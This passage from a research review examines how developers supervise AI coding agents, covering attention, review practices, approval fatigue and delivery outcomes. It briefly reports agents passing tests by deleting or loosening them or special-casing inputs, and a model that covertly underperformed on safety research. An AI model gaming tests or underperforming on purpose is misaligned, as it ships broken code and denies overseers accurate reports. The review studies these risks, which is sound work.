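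These results may not apply to engineers. Only four of the 16 participants were software engineers, and most of the others were designers or product managers. People switched away far more when making videos, where there was little to look at except a spinner, than when building web tools. The median wait was a little over a minute, much shorter than many coding runs. The logs didn't show when people picked up their phones, and five participants said the novelty of the tool affected how much they used it.

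The experiment tested a remedy for waiting. Because everyone had to wait for an agent, with or without Sidecar, it can't show how much harm waiting does compared with coding by hand. Participants described one problem that earlier research on interruptions doesn't quite cover. When they switched to another task, they kept checking whether the agent had finished or got stuck ("Your vigilance is everywhere," one said), so they never fully left the first task or fully started the second.

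### Measuring attention directly

Few experiments have measured attention or mental effort with instruments while people program with AI, and the clearest results come from students using a chat assistant. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from research on distracted drivers. A small motor on the participant's arm or shoulder buzzes every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button each time. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the response.

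Twenty students read short pieces of Java, some with access to Google's Gemini and some without. They were 11.2% slower to respond by pressing a button when they had the chat, yet rated their workload the same. White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing to Gemini, because typing interferes with pressing the button. The students were still almost 7% slower during the quiz that followed, when the chat was gone. The AI did not measurably improve their understanding, but most students scored near the maximum, so the quiz could hardly have shown an improvement.

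Burelli and colleagues, by contrast, found signs that programming with ChatGPT took less mental effort. Sixty students each wrote two Java programs, one with ChatGPT and one without, while sensors recorded their brain activity. A ratio of brain waves that tends to rise with mental effort was lower with AI, but the effect was small and was clear only in the first task. In the second task, students blinked more with AI, which can also indicate less effort. Their heart rate and skin conductance, measured at one of the two universities, showed no difference.

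The experiments may disagree because their tasks differed. In the experiment by Burelli and colleagues, ChatGPT could take over some of the writing. In the one by White and colleagues, the students had to read the code with or without the chat, and using the chat gave them its answers to read and judge as well. If that is right, AI makes writing less demanding but reading more demanding, which would make work harder for supervisors, who write little and read a lot. But the two experiments also measured effort in different ways, and neither used an agent.

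Nobody seems to have run an experiment that measures flow while people supervise agents. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eyes of 37 people as they fixed bugs with either a colleague or GitHub Copilot, but to study trust. The closest model is a laboratory study by Müller and Fritz from before agents, described by Starr and colleagues, in which 17 developers wore sensors while coding and stopped at intervals to rate their emotions and progress. Researchers could repeat this with developers who spend one morning coding by hand and another supervising agents. They would first have to find developers willing to work without agents, which was already METR's main difficulty in 2025.

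## What researchers see when they watch and interview developers

A timed experiment can show that a task took longer, but often can't show how the developer spent the time. Researchers who watch a developer work can see them start an agent, read its output for a minute, switch to another window, and come back to find that the agent stopped long ago to ask a question. If they also interview the developer, they can learn why the developer chose to stop a run or what made a result look wrong.

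Watching and interviewing developers are poor ways to find out how common something is. Researchers can usually study only 10 to 20 people this way, and they often choose people who already use agents heavily. An observer may also change how people work. A developer who has to keep talking about the task, for example, is less likely to scroll through a phone while waiting for an agent.

### Seven stages of supervising one agent

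Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, from earlier research on automation, describes in five stages how a person directs a machine such as an autopilot or an industrial robot. The supervisor plans by working out what the machine can do and setting a goal, then teaches by turning the plan into commands. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and intervenes if necessary, either by returning to teaching and giving new commands or by taking more direct control. Afterwards the supervisor learns from what happened and uses this in the next plan.

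Park and colleagues examined how well this fits coding agents by watching 19 developers with three to 26 years of experience. Each brought a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding sound effects to a game, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers built a first version of a new framework from eight sessions and checked it against the other 11, which led them to drop one stage and add a loop. The final version has seven stages, which are plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

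The bookshop's "in stock only" filter can go through all seven. The programmer starts with a plan. One participant's plans list the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. The programmer may ask an AI to criticise the plan and revise it several times. The supervisor Sheridan describes would then have to translate the plan into commands, but an agent can work from the plan as written, so the programmer does the first round of teaching while planning.

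While the agent runs, the programmer alternates between monitoring and waiting. They might read its reasoning for a minute, see that it is looking in the right files, and then plan another task or, like one participant, watch YouTube. If they look back and find the agent rewriting the whole search page, they stop it and return to planning.

When the agent finishes, the programmer reviews the result, usually in several passes. Suppose the tests pass, but when the programmer opens the page, ticks the box and clicks around, the e-books have vanished. They can teach the agent by telling it that e-books are always in stock, which leads to another round of monitoring or waiting and another review. Or they can fix the condition by hand and go straight back to reviewing. Once satisfied, they may update the project's assets, for example by adding a line about e-books to its AGENTS.md file to guide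 the next task.

Sheridan's framework has no stage for waiting. The participants explicitly distinguished waiting from monitoring, because an agent can work for a long time without them while they do something else. Reviewing is part of monitoring in Sheridan's framework, but the participants treated it as separate work. One explained that a plan can't capture everything the developer intends, so the agent guesses the rest, and the developer can see those guesses only in the result.

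Another, simpler reason is probably that unmerged code can wait, unlike an aircraft in flight, so the developer can leave while the agent runs and check its work afterwards. The developer then has more to check at once.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found two problems with checking an agent's work afterwards. Developers feel distant from code they didn't write, and one called their understanding of it very superficial. They also feel they have to review everything again after each correction, since the agent may have changed other places. If reading a diff takes 10 minutes, the first review and three more after corrections take 40 minutes. This may be partly why some of the developers Park and colleagues watched preferred to make small fixes themselves.

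Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before asking them to draw, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the diagrams. This weakens the evidence for the stages that match Sheridan's but strengthens the evidence for waiting and reviewing, because participants separated these from monitoring even though Sheridan's framework does not.

The researchers then looked for the same stages on Reddit. They started with 41,757 posts from three developer forums between May and August 2026, used a language model to find threads that described supervision, and kept the threads with the most passages about it. That left 102 threads with 12,912 comments. They randomly selected 30 of these threads and labeled 1,114 passages in them by stage.

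| Stage | Closest match in Sheridan's framework | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Part of monitoring | 366 |
| Update assets | Learn | 230 |
| Plan | Plan, plus the first round of teaching | 204 |
| Teach | Teach, after an intervention | 127 |
| Wait | None | 74 |
| Monitor | Monitor | 73 |
| Manual fix | Intervene, by taking direct control | 40 |

People write about what they find difficult or think they have solved, and few need advice about waiting, so these numbers don't show that developers spend five times as long reviewing as waiting.

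The comments are more useful for showing how effort at one stage affects another. Some developers plan thoroughly so that they don't have to monitor the agents while they work, and one reported leaving agents to run for days. They list the files an agent may change, or write one line that defines when the task is done. Some have the agent interview them about missing details, which might have brought up the e-books before anyone wrote any code. Others have more agents review the code, with separate checks for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity. Because an agent may ignore a written rule, developers who keep giving the same instruction sometimes turn it into a hook, which is code that always runs at a set point.

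Some developers deliberately keep work they could delegate. One regularly rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

All these commenters describe what works for them, but nobody has measured whether more planning reduces later correction. Correcting an agent can also create new problems. One developer described long sessions in which the agent built each fix on its own earlier assumptions and drifted from the task.

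### Running several agents at once

Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first to finish. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly did this, and had them demonstrate their setups. Half were doctoral students on internships and only three were software engineers, so the group resembles early adopters more than a typical team. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents, 49% with one and 6% without AI. When they used several, they most often ran three at once.

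Developers who ran several agents at once usually did so because they didn't want to sit idle. One said the old joke about programmers fooling around while their code compiles no longer applies. With five or six agents running, this developer was nearly always answering questions or redirecting one of them, and felt like a full-time coder again.

All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring their agents. One couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another felt like a quarterback while running three sessions, and sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. This is a problem for developers hoping to find flow while running several agents, because becoming absorbed in one agent's task means neglecting the others.

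Long and colleagues grouped the developers' ways of coping into five types: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Developers plan by breaking a large goal into pieces and choosing one to watch closely. They isolate the pieces so that agents don't edit the same files, and 11 of the 14 did this by dividing up the code or the tasks. When one developer let agents overlap, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

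Seven developers kept logs of decisions and results to remind themselves and to give the next session background. One of them now reads many of these notes and reported not looking at code. Ten developers arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. To triage, or decide which agent needed attention first, the developers responded to four signals: an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. Questions and errors were the most urgent signals, but developers missed them most often.

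The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool to help with all five. It warns when two tasks would change the same file, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it on one small project and worked without it on another. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

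| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, and the true gain may be larger, since 14 of the 16 ran out of tasks. Much of the distraction of running several agents therefore seems to come from poor tools. But nobody had to review or merge the code, and the researchers checked only that the changes existed, so completing more tasks may also have meant more mistakes. The study also compared only two ways of supervising agents, so it can't show how either compares with coding by hand.

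The last two rows barely changed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants were much better at knowing when an agent needed them, but little better at knowing what to do about it. Their interviews suggest why. Two said that without the dashboard, they had to work out again what the agent was doing each time they switched sessions, which refreshed their memory. With the dashboard, they no longer had to. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another as not thinking as hard. A third compared it to an engineer becoming a manager, who follows the roadmap but has less of the detail needed to step in.

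Some switching is useful, because part of the effort that the tool removed had kept developers familiar with the work. A better tool might show them which agent needs help, then take them quickly to the relevant code. Long and colleagues recommend something like this, but they haven't tested it.

### How developers kept control in 2025, and what has changed

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. With so small a sample, the true share among experienced developers could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%, even if the 13 had been chosen at random.

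The nine developers who reviewed the code were all working in a field they knew well. Three who were outside their field didn't necessarily read the code, and instead watched the agent's decisions and what the program did. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the system fitted together. So developers read the code when they had the knowledge to judge it, which is sensible, but it means the code was read least where the developer was least likely to spot a bad approach.

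These developers also gave the agent only a few steps at a time. Two had written plans with about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per instruction. Among the survey respondents, 33 said small or simple tasks were suitable for agents and one said they were unsuitable. For complex tasks, three said suitable and 16 said unsuitable. None thought agents could replace human decisions.

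They enjoyed the work, rating it 5.11 out of 6 compared with working without agents. But Huang and colleagues had emailed people active on AI-related GitHub projects, and only 6% replied. The researchers say this makes the survey less useful for learning about developers' feelings. It is better evidence that enthusiasts wanted to stay in control, because they are the people one would most expect to give it up.

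A month after the study ended, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) write that this model made coding agents reliable enough to spread faster. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* compares what four prominent early adopters wrote about their work in 2025 with a 2026 survey of practitioners. The early adopters gave agents only supporting roles and kept accountability for themselves. The practitioners surveyed in 2026 broadly did the same, but they involved agents in much more of the work.

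The observations from 2026 fit this. Some developers in the study by Park and colleagues gave the agent a complete plan and left, which none of the developers Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 seem to have done. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so they can't show how much habits changed. But many developers have probably moved from controlling each step to controlling the plan and the finished result. Huang and colleagues expected some of this, and wrote that better agents might reduce the need for line-by-line review.

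Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work. Ververs and colleagues found that developers also mean different things by collaborating with an agent. Some assign each step to the person, the agent or both, while others think of the whole process as shared. Ververs and colleagues expect these differences to cause friction in teams. A developer who reads every line may well object to reviewing a colleague's change that nobody has read.

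### When developers do find flow

Vibe coders give up much of this control, and some say vibe coding brings flow. For *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 46 Reddit threads and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. They hadn't planned to study flow, but it came up in all three sources, along with joy. One interviewee, who had programmed for 46 years, had given up on some projects because updating one library kept breaking another, but said vibe coding brought back the joy of programming.

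This is evidence against the idea that working with an AI must destroy absorption. Storey, one of the researchers, also took part in the interviews by Starr and colleagues in which developers described losing flow, so the disagreement probably isn't just between two research groups. But people who use the term "vibe coding" in their posts have often taken a side. The LinkedIn posts, which carry real names and are visible to employers, were more positive than the anonymous Reddit ones. The researchers didn't measure flow, and they chose not to count how often people mentioned it.

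One likely reason for this flow is the constant conversation with the AI. A vibe coder asks for a change, looks at the result and asks for the next one, which restores the small goals and quick feedback that flow needs. The same veteran programmer said that the less interaction the AI needs, the more "agentic" it becomes. If flow depends on that interaction, the flow people found in 2025 may fade as agents become able to work alone for longer. Slow responses already interfered with it, and this programmer wanted everything to be ten times faster. But Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed vibe coding by Chou and colleagues in which people spent more than 20% of the time waiting for the AI and still enjoyed the experience.

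The low stakes probably matter as much. People mostly described vibe coding weekend projects, prototypes and tools for themselves. One person had five such tools running and said none was remotely fit to release. If nobody else depends on a program, its author can judge it by using it, without reading the diff. Commenters who reviewed a lot of code were less happy, and one was more exhausted at the end of the day from being "in constant code review mode". An engineer responsible for the bookshop's search page can also work through conversation, but can't safely ignore the code.

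Absorption can also be unwelcome. One commenter felt addicted to using AI for code and described a horrible feeling of living a lie when others admired the results. Pimenova and colleagues mention this as a risk that needs more study.

Some developers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) also say that AI helps them reach flow and stay in it. In *Two's a Crowd* (Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), 14 software engineers with ADHD described working alongside other people and alongside AI. Many people with ADHD find it easier to concentrate when somebody else is working nearby (body doubling). Programmers can also work together on the same code (pair programming). But several participants felt anxious when colleagues watched them or were reluctant to ask for company.

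An agent offers some of the same help without another person watching. Ten of the 14 participants viewed AI tools positively, and they generally described them as pair programming partners that allowed long, uninterrupted periods of flow. One preferred an AI partner to a human one because it doesn't interrupt with small talk. These accounts show that an agent can be less disruptive than a colleague, but they don't show that it is less disruptive than working alone, which is how programmers have usually found flow.

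Another participant worked across two terminals, several agents, notes and the code, and found that this kept up momentum without being overwhelming. Switching between agents doesn't seem to break this developer's concentration, but the same person compared agents to a very fast car with no bird's-eye view to show whether it is going the right way.

Four other participants viewed AI negatively, and one of them avoided it completely. Participants found it tiring to check large amounts of AI-written code for sensitive projects. Pimenova and colleagues also report that waiting for AI output disrupted hyperfocus, the intense concentration that many people with ADHD experience. One participant found a pair programming session stressful because the partner kept giving Claude instructions and changing screens too quickly to follow.

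Help with starting may explain part of the benefit. People with ADHD often find it hard to begin a task, even one that later absorbs them. One participant had agents summarise complex code and produce a first outline, then put their own effort into checking the output. Someone who might otherwise have spent the morning unable to start may have more time to concentrate with an agent, even if it interrupts every few minutes. A respondent to the survey by Huang and colleagues, who had programmed for more than 25 years and was on disability, said agents had made it possible to code again.

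## What code repositories and agent logs show about review and testing

Researchers can watch only a few developers at a time, but code repositories and agent logs cover far more. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, stores each pull request with its diff, comments, test results and the time of every event. Many studies draw on AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. Companies that make agents also log what happens before a pull request exists, such as which actions a developer approved and when the developer stopped the agent.

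For the bookshop's stock filter, the records might show that an agent opened a pull request at 10:02 changing 40 lines in three files, that the tests passed, and that a colleague approved it at 10:09. They wouldn't show whether the colleague thought about e-books. Seven minutes is long enough to read 40 lines, but the colleague could have spent the time on something else and approved the change unread. Records can also make people look more careless than they are. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may inspect a change without leaving any comment.

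### Which changes maintainers merge

Several studies find that maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. The difference may reflect who submitted the change as much as the code itself. In Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues' (2026) *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, an analysis of 40,214 human and agent pull requests, the submitter's attributes had the most influence on whether maintainers merged a change. A similar gap existed before agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from simple bots and 73% of those from people.

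Comparing pull requests from the same developers deals with part of this problem. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues showing that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. Maintainers still merged most of the Claude Code pull requests, but nearly half only after people had revised them.

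A low merge rate may partly reflect how little effort it takes to discard an agent's work. A developer who has an agent try three designs and merges only the best has a merge rate of 33%, even though everything went to plan. Few people would write a feature three times by hand to compare the results.

Researchers can count rejected pull requests more easily than they can find out why maintainers rejected them. *VeeReview* describes a study in which maintainers rejected 46.41% of agents' bug fixes. The researchers identified 14 reasons among 306 of the unmerged pull requests and grouped them into relevance, implementation, technical problems and problems with the agent's provider. In another study, cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the most common problem among rejected changes with review comments was that the code didn't work properly. But maintainers had closed most rejected changes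 without commenting on any particular line. In a third study, researchers inspected 717 closed agent pull requests and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. The known reasons therefore come from rejections that somebody explained, and a maintainer who finds a change pointless may well close it without comment.

Larger changes are less likely to be accepted, a pattern one study found for every agent it examined. It therefore seems sensible to ask agents for small changes, although the tasks that need large changes may also be harder. Findings differ on whether agents' changes are larger than people's.

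Maintainers can also merge bad code. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. A merge rate measures how often maintainers were satisfied, so it misses problems they overlooked, as when a maintainer accepts the stock filter without thinking of e-books.

### Who reviews them

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of public GitHub projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written changes.

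This is less reassuring than it seems because the developer who had prompted the agent was often the only person who reviewed its changes.

| People who examined the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer who wrote it or prompted the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures are averages across projects, with each project counted equally regardless of size. The remaining changes presumably had no human review. Someone other than the author or prompter took part in about 25% of agent changes and 48% of human ones. The difference in the first row also appeared within projects, so it isn't fully explained by people using agents more in projects where they work alone.

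Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result depends on who counts as the author. Agent changes get more independent review than human ones if the agent is the author, but independent review has dropped sharply if the author is the developer who prompted the agent. The second reading seems better, because that developer is likely to overlook whatever the prompt left out, and no colleague learns how the code works.

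Projects also merge agent changes several times faster, with less discussion per line. People may be checking these changes less, or the developer may have already read and corrected the diff in the agent's window before the pull request existed. The merge would look the same in GitHub's records either way.

Human review appears less common in other records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects and found that 71% of the agent ones had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for the human ones. But AI was the only reviewer for 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests, so only about 30% of all agent pull requests had a recorded human review. That is far below the share Agarwal and colleagues found for merged changes in early 2026, though the two studies used different samples and may have counted different things as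 a review.

AI was also the only reviewer in 53% of the reviewed human changes, so programmers who never use agents may also be getting less attention from their colleagues. When people commented on agent changes, 26% of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human changes, so some of what GitHub records as review is developers supervising agents.

Studies also disagree about whether oversight is getting stronger. Agarwal and colleagues found that more agent changes get reviewed than before, but they cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be right if projects began requiring reviews while each reviewer, after dozens of changes that turned out fine, read the next one less closely.

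### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Agent logs show some of what happens before the pull request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%.

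Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Suppose the bookshop's agent needs to open four files, edit two and run the tests. A new user gets seven approval requests, while an experienced user gets none. If the agent mistakenly tries to edit the payment page, both users can catch the mistake. The new user refuses the request, which the log records as a refusal, not an interruption. The experienced user notices the edit in the agent's running commentary and presses stop, which counts as an interruption.

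This is plausible, but other things may have contributed. If experienced users give Claude longer tasks, each turn gives them more time to interrupt, even if they watch no more closely. Also, not every interruption catches a mistake. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's account of the same study, reports that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

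The experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the automatic approval rate passed 40% at roughly 750 sessions. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably left long before then, so the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who stayed.

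Growing trust in an agent resembles a manager's growing trust in an engineer. A manager may ask a new engineer to explain every step, then after a few months look only at the finished work and step in when something seems wrong. At Anthropic, this trust seems to have had some basis. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent also asks questions, as a good engineer does. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

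But people also approve requests because they are tired of being asked. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in August 2026. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. The size of the difference suggests that people think about plans but approve single actions with little thought, though plans may also be wrong more often. Wu and colleagues found a similar split in their survey: 61% of the developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved some type of action without a close look.

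The news report also describes an experiment showing that a person's approval can be weak evidence that they checked the request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and partway through the session it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. A classifier, an AI system that judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands.

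The classifier missed only six of the commands that people caught, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, even careful developers would have to do several times better than 13.6% before their approval was much of a safeguard. The experiment tested single commands, so it doesn't show how well people review a diff.

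Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans would use this classifier unless users had chosen otherwise. After that date, a rise in automatic approval is no longer evidence that users have come to trust the agent, because many of them never chose the setting.

Even when a person has thought about a decision, the agent may have strongly influenced it, and a log would still record the choice as the person's own. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

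### Code that passes the tests but shouldn't be merged

If people don't always review the code closely, the tests have to catch more mistakes. But an agent told to make the tests pass can do so without making the program work. It can delete a failing test, make it less strict, or write code that handles only the tested case. The bookshop's first test expects two results, so a search that always returned two books might pass it.

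Deleting or loosening a test shows up in the diff, and a team can require a person to approve any change to existing tests. Special-casing the tested inputs is harder to spot, because the tests don't change and the new code may look ordinary to someone skimming it. It is unclear how often agents do any of this in real projects.

An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce code a maintainer would reject. It might duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave it in another. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) notes an earlier METR finding that models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers would reject.

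Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to measure this difference. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets an informal request and has to infer the rest from the existing code. One criterion is whether it fixes every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The bookshop's agent would likewise have had to infer that e-books needed separate treatment.

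Each task has a list of grading criteria, some of which are blocking. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a score based on the weighted criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch in October, with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

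Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. The average would be 49% if half of its attempts failed a blocking criterion and scored zero while the rest scored 98%, or if 30% failed and the rest scored 70%. Since no attempt can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of them must have passed every blocking criterion, assuming that all attempts count equally. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition averaged five attempts per task for the previous version and published a separate pass rate, which is a closer measure of whether a maintainer would accept the change.

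The score is still far below the roughly 95% that the best models reach on older tests of bug fixing. Some of the difference comes from harder tasks. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and every model that Cognition compared on both did worse on the newer version. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Stricter grading also explains some of the difference. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the original version accepted 81% fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test.

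FrontierCode may be stricter than real maintainers, too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change made in the original project, partly because Cognition kept finding subtle faults when it checked those changes. An experienced engineer working from the same short request might also score well below 100%, but Cognition compared only models. The score is therefore good evidence that passing tests isn't enough, but weak evidence that agents do worse than people would. Cognition also sells an agent, although low scores for every model don't obviously help it do so.

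A supervisor can't safely rely on an agent's own account of its work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Whether more code means more working software

Agents increase the amount of code. Dubey (2026), in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that matched more than 500,000 GitHub developers with data on their AI use. In that paper, autocomplete increased the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 30%, and interactive agents increased it by 180%. Autonomous agents increased commits by 240% but the number of projects by only 80%. Dubey, who runs a software agency, concludes that there is far more code and only a little more shipped software.

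Commit counts are a poor measure of work, because an agent may save its changes in smaller pieces than a person would. Pull request counts have the same problem. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, published by Faros AI, which sells analytics, reports that using coding assistants was associated with 98% more merged pull requests but only 21% more completed tasks, or about 1.6 times as many pull requests per task. Delivery across whole organisations stayed flat.

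Agarwal and colleagues found that merge times had lengthened for both agent and human changes. One would expect this if checking were delaying delivery and a queue were growing, but it may also mean that people have started to review changes they used to approve without checking.

DORA, a Google programme that studies how software teams work, has produced the largest body of research on delivery. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that teams that use AI more now deliver more software but have less stable releases, which roughly means that more changes fail and need repair. A year earlier, teams that used AI more delivered less, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). Teams seem to have learned to release faster with AI but not yet to release safely. However, the 2025 findings come from a survey of nearly 5,000 people rather than from delivery records,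 and the least stable teams may have had other problems that also led them to adopt AI.

In the DORA report, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) write that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the weaknesses of struggling ones. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 3,100 blog posts and online discussions. They theorise that the effect of agents on software depends on how a team organises its reviews and how much its reviewers know. This theory is plausible and would explain why the average results are so mixed, but it is based on what practitioners write and still needs testing.

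Newer figures on failures are harder to interpret. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI, states that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. These figures can't both be true of the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half, and agents usually increase that number. The two figures probably come from different groups or different kinds of average.

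The same post reports a more modest estimate, in which the share of released changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If agents also help a team go from releasing 100 changes a month to 200, its monthly failures rise from five to 12. Somebody has to diagnose each failure in code that perhaps nobody on the team wrote.

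## What developers report in surveys

Repository records show when a developer approved a change, but researchers have to ask developers whether the work was absorbing, tiring or dull. Surveys reach more people than interviews do, and researchers can count the answers because everyone gets the same questions.

Developers' reports of how fast they work need checking. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Developers are the best judges of whether an afternoon's work was absorbing, but when they compare their current work with their work before AI, they have to rely on memory, which may make the past seem better than it was.

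Four surveys cover the subject in some depth. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), 48 people rated 26 activities and experiences, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of the same 95 engineers, six months apart. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers, using 132 questionnaires, 53 interviews and 200,000 Claude Code session records.

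| Survey | When people answered | Who they were | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vella and Blincoe | October 2024 and April 2025 | Professional engineers, nearly half in New Zealand | Mostly Copilot and ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Anthropic's engineers and researchers | Claude, mainly through Claude Code |
| Mali and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 33 software engineers, 9 students, 6 researchers or teachers | "AI", with no definition |
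| Wu and colleagues | August and September 2026 | Agent users, most of them in the United States | Coding agents, most often Claude Code |

None of these surveys used a random sample of programmers. Mali and colleagues recruited through a university mailing list and online communities, where people with strong views on AI are probably more likely to respond. Anthropic's staff were answering questions about their employer's product, and the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for their names. Wu and colleagues offered about six dollars for a response and received 583, but kept only 203. They discarded 251 responses, all from social media posts and referrals, because people had finished in less than 13 minutes a survey designed to take 20 to 30. The 79 people recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform, showed the same main patterns as the rest, which is some reassurance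 that the screening worked.

All four main results also leave out people who don't use AI. This excludes developers who tried agents and gave up, which probably makes the results too favourable. Mali and colleagues separately analysed answers from nine people who had never programmed with AI. These nine rated programming without AI almost exactly as users did, but expected programming with AI to be much worse than users found it. They also expected to switch tasks less with AI, whereas users reported switching more.

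### Less time writing, a larger share of it checking

Vella and Blincoe asked whether people spent more or less time on six tasks when they used an AI assistant, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Only reviewing code averaged above the midpoint, at 3.15.

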